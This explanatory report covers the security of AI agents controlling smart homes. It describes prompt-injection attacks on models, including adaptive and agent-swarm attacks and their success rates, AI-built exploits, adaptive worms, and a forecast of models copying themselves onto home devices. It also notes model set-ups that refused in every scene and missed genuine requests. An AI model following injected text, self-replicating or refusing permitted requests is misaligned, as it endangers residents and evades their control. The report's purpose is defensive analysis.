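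| Set-up | Wrong actions (of 14) | Genuine requests completed (of 3) | Asked the resident (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple detectors | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Vision model, video only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vision model with a scene description | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vision model with a speech transcript | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Audio-visual model | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Audio-visual model with a scene description | 1 | 0 | 14 |
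| Audio-visual model with a transcript | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Three votes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Three specialist roles | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A judge choosing between two models' decisions | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The simple detectors, which stand in for conventional software that reacts to a wake word, a body position or a word on a screen, acted every time. Most of the nine model set-ups took at most one wrong action but completed no genuine request. One exception was the vision model with added speech transcripts, which were full of errors and raised its wrong actions to four. The other was the set-up with a judge, which carried out one of the two spoken commands. None of the nine raised the alarm for the real fall.

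The most accurate model set-up used separate calls to the model for three specialist roles, and it scored 82% by refusing in every scene. The audio-visual model with a transcript never acted wrongly, but it scored 6% because it asked the resident every time, and asking counted as correct in only one scene. This caution may not be reliable, because when the researchers ran a version of this model five times, its decision changed between runs in 16 of the 17 scenes.

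The researchers conclude that homes should combine detectors with models. By their calculation, picking the better of the two in each scene would be right 94% of the time, compared with 76% for the video-only model. This is weak evidence for their conclusion, because the detectors always act and the video-only model never does, so picking the better one requires already knowing whether to act. Combining them may still work well for falls, since a motion sensor could raise the alarm and a model could rule out yoga poses, but the researchers didn't build such a system.

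The sample is also very small. A model that completes half of all genuine requests has a one-in-eight chance of missing three in a row. One that acts wrongly in 10% of such scenes has a 23% chance (0.9^14) of getting through 14 without a mistake. The main models were fairly small, openly available ones, so the results are weak evidence about Gemini or Claude. Even so, the larger one needs about 60 GB of graphics memory, too much to run constantly in a home. The researchers did not run the detectors but noted what one would do in each scene. Every scene contained something that would set one off, so the detectors' 14 wrong actions were built into the test.

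### Mistakes that need no attacker

An agent that makes mistakes with ordinary requests will probably also make them when someone is trying to mislead it. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested six models on the hardest part of HomeBench, a collection of 175,000 smart-home test cases. Each request in this part mixes valid instructions for several devices with invalid ones, such as an instruction for a device the home doesn't have. The best model in the original HomeBench tests had a success score of 38% on these requests.

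On a sample of 250, GPT-5 mini, a version of Grok 4 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b each scored about 86% without special preparation. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, scored 34%. These are F1 scores, which combine *precision*, the share of the model's commands that are correct, with *recall*, the share of the required commands that it gives. F1 gives credit for partly correct answers, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier 38%.

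Suppose that a request calls for three commands, and the model gives those three plus one it shouldn't. Its precision is 3/4 and its recall is 1:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 1 / (0.75 + 1) ≈ 0.86, or 86%.

An average of 86% could therefore mean that the agent does one unwanted thing on every request of this kind, or that most requests go perfectly and a few go very badly. The difference hardly matters if the extra command is for a lamp, but it matters more if the command is for a lock.

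Five of the six models scored lower when they worked in repeated steps, as agents do. Four dropped by about one point, well within the margin of error, and Gemma dropped by nearly seven. On the researchers' own tests of what an agent does when something in the home fails, no model scored above 49%, though each score was based on only 25 tests.

*SmartBench* is closer to the problem of the hacked thermostat, because it tests whether models notice that something is wrong, such as a heater and an air conditioner running at the same time or a door left unlocked while everyone is out. Half of its 4,400 cases are normal. Some cases are snapshots of 62 devices, and others are sequences of events.

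| Model | Problems found, snapshots | False alarms, snapshots | Problems found, sequences | False alarms, sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69% | 6% | 49% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85% | 30% | 80% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 47% | 91% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 42% | 59% | 40% |

The false-alarm columns give the share of normal cases that the model called abnormal. If it checked a normal home every hour, Gemini 3 Pro would raise about seven false alarms a day at the snapshot rate (24 × 0.30). GPT-5 would raise one or two, but it missed nearly a third of the real problems.

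Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1 score for sequences, at 68%. This is barely better than the 67% a program would score by calling every sequence abnormal, since it would find all the problems and be right half the time. Models also struggled to name the devices responsible. Even for snapshots, the best model's list overlapped with the correct one by just under half on average.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. In small samples, adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the average F1 by 7.5 points for sequences and 9.8 for snapshots. Real faults may look different from the test cases, because GPT-5 wrote some of the normal cases and the researchers created the abnormal ones by editing normal ones. Still, a resident shouldn't count on an agent to notice a false reading.

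### How well newer models resist injected text

Tests of injected text cover more capable models, but few focus on homes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in settings that included home automation. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

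Even against Opus, contestants succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Unlike most attackers, they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers had also asked companies to turn off their separate filters. Gray Swan, the security company behind the competition, has repeated it several times, most recently in August 2026, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

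Some AI companies also publish results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* covers the card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026. When a model controlled a web browser, 31.5% of attempts to hijack it succeeded without added safeguards and 0.5% with them. The safeguards therefore stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but a resident who runs an open model at home would have to do without them.

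Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios. On Gray Swan's more general test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external test of this kind.

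OpenAI's figures show that attacks are harder to resist when they arrive through a tool. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. For attacks in emails, web pages and tool results, the rate was 3.77%. The rates come from different tests and are only roughly comparable, but the second is more relevant to a home agent, which receives device names and logs through tools.

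An attacker who can retry is also more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 used a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would give a 98% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.822^20). The measured rate was only 78.6% after 200 attempts, because in some cases every attempt failed. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, which is a good reason not to apply a result from one setting to another.

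### When attackers adjust to the defence

A model can do well on a fixed set of attacks because its developers have seen similar ones. Real attackers can revise an attack that fails, and researchers imitate this with *adaptive* attacks, which use the result of each attempt to improve the next.

Published defences have done badly against adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined two defences that work through the prompt. One marks text to help the model tell trusted from untrusted parts, and the other repeats the user's request after the outside text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive ones succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. The gap was smaller in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). Across several defences on a small open model, the average success rate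 of the strongest attack rose from 21.7% to 41.8% when the attacks were adaptive.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups meant to stop a model revealing secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The only defence that held, through 15,000 attacks, was ordinary software that checked each reply before the user received it. Software can search a reply for a known password, but a home can't simply copy this check because an unwanted command to open the window looks exactly like a wanted one.

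Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding recent test. Sixteen AI agents worked together on each attack, sharing notes and making up to 320 attempts between them. The 100 scenarios drew on tools from 53 areas, including lighting, thermostats and home appliances. A scenario counted as resisted only if every attempt failed.

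| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted, first 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted, all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open) | 1% | 1% |

The attackers had to make the model call a tool unrelated to the user's request, usually a harmless one, such as a tool that records someone's blood pressure. This makes the test more relevant to homes than one about stolen passwords. A model may refuse to send a password to a stranger because the action itself looks wrong, but switching on a heater looks normal, so the model can only refuse if it works out that the resident didn't ask for it.

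The success of the attacks depended heavily on which model the attacker used. The table shows attacks by Gemini 4 Argon. When Gemini 3.6 Flash was the attacker, Argon resisted 150 attempts in every scenario. A home assistant could therefore become easier to attack as attackers get access to better models, even if the assistant itself doesn't change.

Kurakin and colleagues turned off the defences that Google runs outside the model for this test, and they didn't test Claude or GPT. In a smaller test with those defences on, 6 of 80 attacks on the older Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded within 25 attempts. The attacking agents also learned the result of every attempt, which an outsider attacking someone else's home usually can't. But an attacker could practise on their own copy of the same assistant and send the resident only the attack that worked.

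### Injected text on the public web

Few people are likely to come across injected text by chance. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues found it on about one in 124,000 pages in a web crawl from October 2025, excluding pages they reached through targeted searches. Website operators had written about 80% of the instructions in the crawl. Across the whole collection, thousands of instructions were meant to protect a site's content or detect AI visitors, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases.

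Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether 13 models would follow the instructions while summarising web pages. Smaller models followed them up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the format kept the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Keeping a device's name in a clearly labelled field might help hubs in a similar way, although the experiment covered only web pages.

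An agent that read 100 randomly chosen pages a day would encounter injected text about once every three years. At the 8% rate, it would follow the text about once in 40 years, and the instruction probably wouldn't concern a home device. This is a rough estimate, because real browsing isn't random and a search for known phrases misses new ones. Google's search of a web archive also showed that the number of malicious pages is growing. The estimate leaves out the more serious danger of an attacker who picks a particular household and sends it text directly, as in the calendar attack on Gemini.

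### Enough for a lamp, not for a lock

A model's judgement is enough to protect a lamp, because if a determined attacker succeeds against a strong model 2% of the time, a light occasionally comes on. Front doors, windows and heaters need other safeguards too, because the attacker can keep trying and one mistake can let in a burglar or start a fire.

Device actions that could hurt someone need limits built into software or hardware that the model can't override, so that the limits hold even when the model is wrong. Making the model more cautious isn't enough, because a model that refuses whenever it is unsure may also ignore a resident who has fallen. Better scores on today's tests wouldn't be enough either, because attackers will have better models too.

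## Why do known flaws in home devices stay open?

Known flaws stay open because fixing one depends on several people, any of whom may fail to act. Someone has to find the flaw in a particular model and report it to the maker. The maker then has to write and deliver a fix, which the owner often has to install. Many devices never get a fix because the maker no longer supports them or never checked whether they have the flaw.

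### One router flaw, fifteen models

In early 2017, a researcher published a flaw in Netgear's DGN2200 home routers, now listed as CVE-2017-6334. The flaw let anyone who could log in to the router run their own commands on it. In *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street*, Tay, Nath and colleagues (2026) traced what happened to 15 Netgear models that they or others had linked to this flaw.

| What happened | Models |
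|---|---|
| Netgear confirmed the flaw and released a fix | 1 |
| Netgear confirmed the flaw but declined to fix it | 6 |
| The researcher reported the model, and Netgear replied that it wasn't vulnerable | 2 |
| The researcher reported the model, and Netgear replied that it didn't exist | 1 |
| Nobody reported the model, but the published attack works on it | 5 |

At least 11 of the 15 models are vulnerable and have never had a fix. Tay and colleagues could not confirm the flaw in the three models that Netgear disputed, so it remains uncertain whether those are vulnerable.

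A flaw can escape notice in some models even after it becomes public, as it did in the five unreported Netgear models. The original researcher had access to only a few routers. Netgear was better placed to search because it has the code for all its models. It added six models to the list but missed these five.

Flaws are harder to find because much of a device's firmware consists of free libraries that the maker did not write. A flaw in one library can appear in hundreds of models. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2022) found that these libraries were five years out of date on average. *AutoFirm* (2024) examined more than 6,000 firmware files and 349 libraries and found that makers rarely replace old versions. A new device can therefore contain flaws that have been public for years.

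Makers don't always respond to reports of flaws. The camera company Meari at first ignored messages about its exposed baby monitors. Even when a maker accepts a report, it may not tell owners about the flaw. According to Tay and colleagues, TP-Link publishes security notices only for flaws that its own staff rate as critical.

Netgear declined to patch six router models because they had reached *end of life*, the point at which a maker stops supporting a product. The routers still worked, so their owners had little reason to replace them. Makers sell home devices in large numbers at low prices, and each extra year of updates costs them money but brings in no more from past buyers.

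### Two days or nine years

The Netgear flaw has a long history:

- **Early 2017:** The researcher publishes the flaw.
- **March 2022:** CISA adds it to a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used.
- **May 2026:** Tay and colleagues present their study, in which at least 11 models still have no fix.

DJI, by contrast, closed the flaw in the cloud service for its robot vacuums with two server patches, two days apart. Once a server fix reaches all the servers, it protects every customer, including those who never hear about the flaw.

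A flaw in a device's own firmware stays open until the device is updated. For example, D-Link's DCS-930L camera has a flaw (CVE-2019-10999) in versions before 2.16.01, and a camera still running one of those versions is vulnerable however long ago D-Link released the fix. Someone who set up the camera years ago and now sees its pictures only through a hub may never open the D-Link app or website where a notice might appear.

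Vendor clouds have an advantage because the vendor can fix them without waiting for each customer to act, although a flaw in the cloud can expose every customer at once. A device that works only on the home network doesn't have that weakness, but fixing it may depend on thousands of owners acting separately.

Automatic firmware updates install without any action by the owner, as long as the device is switched on and can reach the maker's servers. Blocking a suspect camera from the internet is otherwise a sensible precaution, but it also blocks these updates. Frank Ebbers of the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research in Germany also asks who pays if a faulty automatic update causes damage. His example is a portable heart monitor, but an update that disables a heater in winter could also do harm.

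### How old is the firmware in use?

Ebbers measured the age of firmware from records that a search engine for connected devices gathered between October 2015 and November 2021. Fraunhofer ISI's *Smart speakers, wearables and sensors* reports an age of 689 days in Germany and 930 days across the EU at the end of that period.

The sample is less complete than its size suggests. The institute describes data from 52 billion devices, but it must have counted some more than once, because the world had far fewer connected devices. Only 175 million, or about 0.3%, provided enough information to analyse. This kind of search engine also finds only devices that respond to connections from the internet, so it misses most thermostats and lamps behind a home router.

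Firmware age also can't show who caused the delay. If a thermostat's firmware is 930 days old, the owner may have ignored several updates, or the maker may not have released any.

Tay and colleagues came closer to separating these explanations by testing the newest firmware as well as older versions. They collected 54 published attacks from 2010 to 2025 and ran them against the firmware of 566 router and camera models from eight makers, using software that imitates the hardware. They counted each pairing of a model with an attack that worked on it:

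| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The attack worked on at least one version of the model's firmware | 467 |
| Of these, no public notice had named the model as affected | 422 |
| Of those 422, the attack still worked on the newest version | 260 |

In 260 of the 422 cases, an owner could have installed every update and still been vulnerable. In the other 162, a newer version had apparently fixed the flaw, but owners received no notice that their model needed it.

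Publishing an attack can put some owners at greater risk. An attacker can try it on any similar model, while an owner who doesn't find their model on the official list of affected models will probably assume that it is safe. Tay and colleagues argue that researchers and makers need to check more carefully which models a flaw affects. They don't conclude that researchers should keep flaws secret.

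The 260 cases involve 181 models, almost a third of those in the study. An internet search found more than 1.04 million devices of these models. The search counted matching devices, not successful attacks, and some owners may have turned off the vulnerable feature. The proportion of affected models may be quite different for locks or heaters, which the researchers did not test. Still, the study shows that a fully updated device can remain vulnerable to known attacks, even if it comes from an established maker.

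### Support periods that buyers can't find

A buyer who wants to avoid an abandoned device needs to know its *support period*, the time during which the maker supplies security updates. In September and October 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, looked for the support periods of 184 products, including door locks, thermostats, garage door controllers and hubs. They spent up to three minutes on each product's page on the maker's website and up to three more searching Google.

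Most of the pages had no answer. The FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024) reports that 163 of the 184, or 88.6%, gave neither a support period nor an end date. The Google search found information for 60 products, of which 43 had nothing on their product pages. Adding these 43 to the 21 products with information on their pages gives the number for which either method worked:

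21 + 43 = 64 of 184, or 35%.

For the other 120 products, a buyer who spent six minutes looking would have found nothing.

The answers about support periods weren't always reliable either. One product page promised "lifetime" support, but the maker's support pages showed that security updates had stopped in 2021. For another product, Google's AI summary gave the battery life, three to six months, as the support period.

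The staff did not open manuals or warranty documents linked from the product pages, so some makers may have published the information there. But the staff drew most of the products from lists of recommended devices, and little-known brands may well disclose less. The survey also measured only what makers tell buyers, not how long they support a product or how often they update it.

FTC staff suggested that a maker who offers a written warranty without disclosing the support period may be breaking US warranty law. They also wrote that failing to provide updates could count as an unfair or deceptive practice. These staff views on how existing law might apply don't create a new duty for makers.

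### What the law requires, and from when

New laws in the UK and the EU address several of these failures, but mostly for products not yet sold.

| Rules | Start date | What makers must do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK product security regime | 29 April 2024 | Avoid shared default passwords, publish a contact for reporting flaws and state the support period | No minimum support period |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | 11 September 2026 | Report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | No duty to fix older products |
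| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | 11 December 2027 | Meet security requirements and handle flaws throughout the support period, normally at least five years | Most devices supplied earlier |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Rules adopted in March 2024 | Meet the programme's standards if they want to use the label | Voluntary |

In the UK, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and regulations made under it in 2023 require makers to publish the minimum period for which they will supply security updates, with an end date. This is the information that the FTC staff had trouble finding. But a maker can comply by publishing a very short period. Makers must also say when a person who reports a flaw will get a reply, but these rules do not require them to fix it. Some products, including smart meters and electric-car chargers, are exempt because other rules cover them.

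The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, goes further by requiring makers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Once a maker learns that this is happening to its product, it has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, and it must also inform affected users. Unusually, these reporting duties cover products already on the market, so a resident may now learn that criminals are attacking an old camera. The maker doesn't have to report a flaw that nobody is known to be exploiting, and reporting a flaw doesn't oblige it to repair a camera it has stopped supporting.

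The main duties, which apply from December 2027, address more of the stages at which repairs fail. Makers will have to track the components in their products, deal with flaws without delay and provide free security updates. Where automatic updates are suitable, they must be on by default, with a way to opt out. The support period must reflect how long people can reasonably expect to use the product, and it must be at least five years unless they are likely to use it for less time. A maker of door locks may therefore have to offer considerably more than five years.

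These duties don't apply to devices that makers supplied before 11 December 2027, unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A thermostat supplied in November 2027 and used for 15 years could remain exempt until 2042. The Act also mostly exempts free software that people develop outside a business. This makes sense for volunteers, but the people who write a community connector may have fewer legal duties than the company that makes the lamp it controls.

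An earlier EU law is a reason for caution about how quickly the new rules will help. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, has required organisations to protect personal data since 2018. After it took effect, the age of devices rose by an average of 99 days in 28 of the 35 European countries that Fraunhofer ISI compared, although it fell worldwide. Ebbers suggests that people may have come to see updates as the companies' responsibility. The data don't test this explanation, and the privacy law has no equivalent of the new five-year minimum.

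The United States has no general federal requirement of this kind for consumer devices. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* describes a Senate bill from August 2017 that would have set minimum security standards for connected devices the government buys. A later version became law in December 2020, but it also covers only government purchases.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, designed the Cyber Trust Mark to help ordinary buyers identify products that meet security standards. The label includes a code that buyers can scan to find details such as the support period. UL Solutions, the company the FCC had chosen to lead the programme, withdrew in December 2025 after the FCC opened an inquiry into its links with China. No product had carried the label by then. Even if the label succeeds, it will be voluntary, and the sellers of unofficial TV boxes are unlikely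 to apply for it.

None of these rules requires anyone to find and repair the vulnerable devices already in people's homes. A maker that has gone out of business can't repair them, and the resident usually can't write new firmware.

### From fix to attack in an hour

A security update can help attackers as well as owners, because an attacker can compare the old software with the new to work out the flaw. This used to take experts weeks. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this work Anthropic's models could do without help. Given 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox web browser, the company's Mythos Preview model built working attacks for eight, the first in just under an hour. It also succeeded with eight of 21 fixes for Windows, where it didn't have the source code, at an average cost of about $2,000 each.

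Firefox normally updates itself, and Mozilla, its developer, releases fixes quickly, but the median delay between a fix appearing in Firefox's public source code and reaching users was still 19 days. Fixes often take much longer to reach home devices, and Xiao and colleagues expect these devices to become more exposed. But the researchers did not test any home devices, and their Firefox attacks ran against one part of the browser rather than the whole program. An attacker would also have to find vulnerable devices and reach them.

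If a device never gets a fix, it hardly matters whether an attack takes an hour or a month to build. Attackers have had nine years to use the Netgear flaw. AI may make more difference to obscure devices, which attackers have tended to leave alone because each product takes time to study and offers little in return. In Vennavally-Rao (2026), *Hackers’ new weapon could soon hide in your smart home*, Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto similarly says that smart-home devices have poor security because people thought of them as low-value targets, and that AI could make them useful for reaching more sensitive machines.

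A *worm* is a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to another. Older worms relied on particular flaws, so patching those flaws could stop them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Papernot's team, describes an experimental worm that uses language models to adapt its attack to each machine on a test network, which included connected devices. Fixing one flaw would not reliably stop a worm like this.

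On 12 October 2026, Anthropic warned that AI models that copy themselves might soon be able to run without powerful computers. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) write that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap home devices. The small models they tested could do many of the necessary steps but made mistakes when combining them. Larger models completed the whole process, but only in simplified tests.

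The warning is a forecast based on how quickly small models have improved, not a report of an outbreak. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each copy would probably take a day or more, and that internet providers could notice the large files moving between devices. A network as large as Kimwolf would have only about as much computing power as 40 high-end AI chips. But patching would be a poor defence, because the devices most likely to host such a program are cheap ones that often have no updates to install.

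### What this means for a home agent

Residents who connect an agent to their home can update the hub and replace a router that its maker no longer supports, but they can't find out whether a thermostat has a flaw that its maker never looked for, and often can't find out when its updates will end. Even in a home that is up to date today, devices will gradually lose support while the agent continues to read from them and send them commands.

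Whoever sets an agent's permissions therefore has to assume that some of the connected devices will never be fixed. For example, the agent has too much control over the front door if the door's security depends on the thermostat getting its next update.

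## What should an agent be allowed to do in a home with insecure devices?

An agent can freely use devices that do little harm and are easy to reset, such as lamps. It should need a person's approval to switch on a boiler or look through a camera, and in most homes it shouldn't be able to unlock a door at all. Ordinary software outside the model should enforce these limits.

### A battery monitor that could read door codes

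Smart-home platforms faced a similar problem with apps ten years ago. Fernandes, Jung and Prakash examined 499 apps for Samsung's SmartThings in *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (2016). Each app requested "capabilities", and each capability covered several commands. At least 276 of the apps (55%) had access to commands or data that they never used, because the capabilities were too broad. For example, an app that locked the door automatically needed only the lock command but got the unlock command too.

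A second design flaw gave 213 apps (43%) capabilities they hadn't asked for. If a resident let an app check the battery in a door lock, SmartThings also let the app open the lock and set its entry codes. Fernandes and colleagues built a fake battery monitor that captured new door codes and sent them by text message. They showed 22 SmartThings users the installation screens for such an app. Twenty would have let it monitor the lock, and only three realised that it could send the codes to someone else. The sample is small, but the participants were enthusiasts, who probably understood the system better than most residents.

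Apps could also fake events. One test app with no permissions sent a false carbon monoxide report that appeared to come from a real detector, which caused a separate alarm app to sound the siren. Another used one line of code to turn off a "vacation mode" that switches lights on and off to make an empty home look occupied.

SmartThings replied in 2016 that it had already made several improvements and that its approval process for apps had protected customers. It later replaced the technology behind those apps and set its shutdown for 31 December 2022. In December 2024 it restricted personal access tokens, which let outside programs control a home. SmartThings' *Changes To Personal Access Tokens (PAT)* calls them a security risk because their permissions are broad, and says the company can't really tell who is using them. New tokens now expire after 24 hours. For lasting connections, SmartThings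 recommends OAuth, a login system that can limit a program to named permissions.

Broad permissions are hard to withdraw once people have built things that depend on them, which is a good reason to start an agent with narrow ones. About 40,000 older SmartThings tokens were still in use, roughly half of them for Home Assistant, and the company left them alone to avoid breaking people's smart-home setups. The same difficulty arose in the app study, where 68 apps already relied on access they had never requested.

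### What an agent's login can reach

Home Assistant's user accounts cannot securely restrict an agent, because the project assumes that every logged-in user has the owner's access, according to its security page. *People and user configuration* describes two levels, administrators and other users, and says that other users cannot reach the system settings, but this separation is only a convenience. An older version of the documentation said that owners would be able to restrict other accounts "in the future".

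In *WTH no access control*, a post on the Home Assistant forum, a resident reports removing the alarm, locks and garage gates from the family's dashboards but finding that relatives could still reach them through the app's search and history. The resident described the devices as "Not secured, not protected, just hidden". Add-on software can give users even more access. Debian's *CVE-2026-53453* describes a file editor for Home Assistant that, before version 2.5.2, let any logged-in user run any of the hub's services.

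The documentation for Hassette, a third-party program that connects to the hub, warns that a long-lived token has the same permissions as the account that created it. The recommended setup for ha-mcp, the community connector, uses an administrator's token, so the agent's token carries an administrator's permissions. Anyone who steals such a token can bypass the agent and its tools and send commands straight to the hub. In May and June 2026, Home Assistant disclosed two flaws in its phone apps that could leak access tokens, both now fixed.

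A separate account for the agent, without administrator rights, is still worthwhile. The official connector's address for device control doesn't require those rights, so the agent can switch lamps without them. If something goes wrong, the resident can delete the account without locking out the family. Since December, Home Assistant has also shown when each long-lived token was last used, according to Releasebot's *Home Assistant Release Notes* (2026), so the resident could notice if a token was used while the agent was switched off.

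Giving each device its own credential limits the damage if one is stolen. If the thermostat's login works only for the thermostat, a thief who copies it can't use it to open the lock. This protection depends on the vendor checking which device each login is for, which DJI failed to do for its vacuums. Separate credentials also don't limit what a misled agent can do, because the hub holds all of them and uses whichever one the agent's command needs.

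### Exposing fewer devices

The simplest safeguard is to leave a device off the list of entities that the agent can reach. If the agent has no tool for the front door, injected text can't make it call one. This protection needs no extra computation and doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

Limiting an agent to a list of approved devices fails when a device on the list controls one that isn't. A sample app that Fernandes and colleagues wrote to explain how SmartThings worked unlocks a door whenever someone turns on a certain switch. In a home with a rule like that, an agent with access to the switch can unlock the door even though the lock isn't on its list. Before giving an agent access to a device, a resident needs to check which automations react to it.

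The agent may also infer information that the list was supposed to hide. *AC4A* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents, gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read this week's calendar but not next week's. The agent can still learn something about next week from a meeting marked as weekly. Similarly, a heating schedule can reveal when a home is empty even if the agent can't read the motion sensors.

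A short list of exposed entities also makes the agent less useful, which is why Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez rejected this approach. A resident can recover some of the lost usefulness by keeping the lock itself off the list and exposing a script with one fixed effect, such as "lock the doors and turn off the lamps", so that the agent can lock the doors but not unlock them.

### Limits that the model can't change

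An agent needs a thermostat to heat a room, so hiding the thermostat from the agent won't work. Instead, ordinary code can check each command before it reaches the device and reject any that breaks a fixed limit, such as a maximum target of 22 °C.

A limit is safer if it doesn't depend on a reading that an attacker can fake. Suppose that the hacked thermostat from the earlier example keeps reporting 9 °C in a bedroom that is really at 21 °C. A maximum target of 22 °C won't help, because the heater will run for as long as the reading stays below the target. A maximum running time would stop the heater whatever the thermostat reports. If the heater warms the room by 2 °C an hour and the code switches it off after one hour, the room reaches 23 °C. The code must also enforce a pause, or the agent could start the heater again immediately. A cut-out inside the heater that measures its own temperature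 is better still, because it works even if the hub fails.

*AC4A* treats the agent as untrusted and guarantees only that its actions stay within the permissions a person has granted. It can't guarantee that an action is correct, so an agent allowed to set any temperature from 16 to 22 °C can still choose 22 °C for no good reason. It also assumes that the person chose the permissions well.

Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*, tested a similar division of labour on network gateways, which connect groups of devices to a wider network, but not on home agents. Language models proposed combinations of ten prepared defences, and ordinary code made the final choice. In tests with 500 and 1,000 decisions, the system never activated defences that conflicted. The code was designed to rule out conflicts, so this result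 mainly shows that it worked. False data could still influence which defences the models proposed, but it couldn't add an action outside the ten.

*Mesa-core*, a community project for Home Assistant, applies the idea to homes. This free library, which can be built into connectors, sorts entities into four groups: act freely, ask first, read-only and never. By default, an agent can control lights freely, locks and alarm panels are off-limits, and everything else needs approval. When several rules apply, the library uses the strictest one, and it blocks anything it can't verify. It can also set limits by time, such as a maximum speaker volume after 10 pm.

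The developer reports that a connector with mesa-core blocked every attempted action on off-limits devices, while connectors without it blocked 10–16%. Nobody appears to have evaluated the project independently, and the test summary is hosted under the same GitHub account as the library. Because the figures only measure whether the code enforces its settings, even accurate ones wouldn't show how often the agent does something harmful with a device it may use freely.

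The settings that limit the agent also need protection, because an attacker who can change a limit doesn't have to bypass it, as ha-mcp's exposed policy pages showed.

### Asking a person

For actions that are sometimes right and sometimes dangerous, the code can require the resident's confirmation. The request has to appear on the hub or the phone, outside the conversation with the agent. In the second attack on Gemini, a resident's "yes" to a harmless question counted as permission to operate a device. A separate screen that reads "Switch on the boiler?" with two buttons removes that ambiguity, because the model doesn't write the question or interpret the answer.

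The approval screen should use a name that the resident chose for the device. If the name comes from the manufacturer or a service provider, whoever controls it can make a dangerous request look harmless. Showing which data led to the request would also help. A resident sitting in a cool bedroom could spot the problem if the screen read "The agent wants to open the window because the bedroom sensor reports 38 °C."

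Confirmation stops an attack only if the person understands the question and knows the true state of the home. A resident at work who receives the same message about the window can't easily tell whether the reading is false. Residents may also misunderstand the question, since most participants in the SmartThings survey approved access without realising what it allowed. The agent should therefore describe the physical result, such as "unlock the front door", and avoid technical terms such as "capability".

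### Tracking what influenced an action

The agent would need to ask fewer questions if it could tell the resident's commands from commands in a stranger's text. Researchers at Google DeepMind and other institutions designed CaMeL (2025) to make this distinction. One model reads only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside data and extracts the values the program needs. Ordinary code runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks that record against a set of rules before every tool call.

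For the request "make the bedroom warmer", the program might read the temperature, add two degrees and set the thermostat. An instruction hidden in the sensor's name can't add a step that opens the window, because the program is written before any software reads the name. A false temperature can still get through, because the program uses the number the sensor reports. The rules can limit the consequences by letting that number affect the heater but not the lock.

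*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes rules of this kind for agents in general. One covers unfiltered outside information triggering a moderate- or high-sensitivity tool that writes data or runs commands. Another covers every route from an untrusted agent to a sensitive tool, including routes through a trusted agent. In a home, the second rule would apply if a vacuum maker's assistant asked the resident's agent to open the door.

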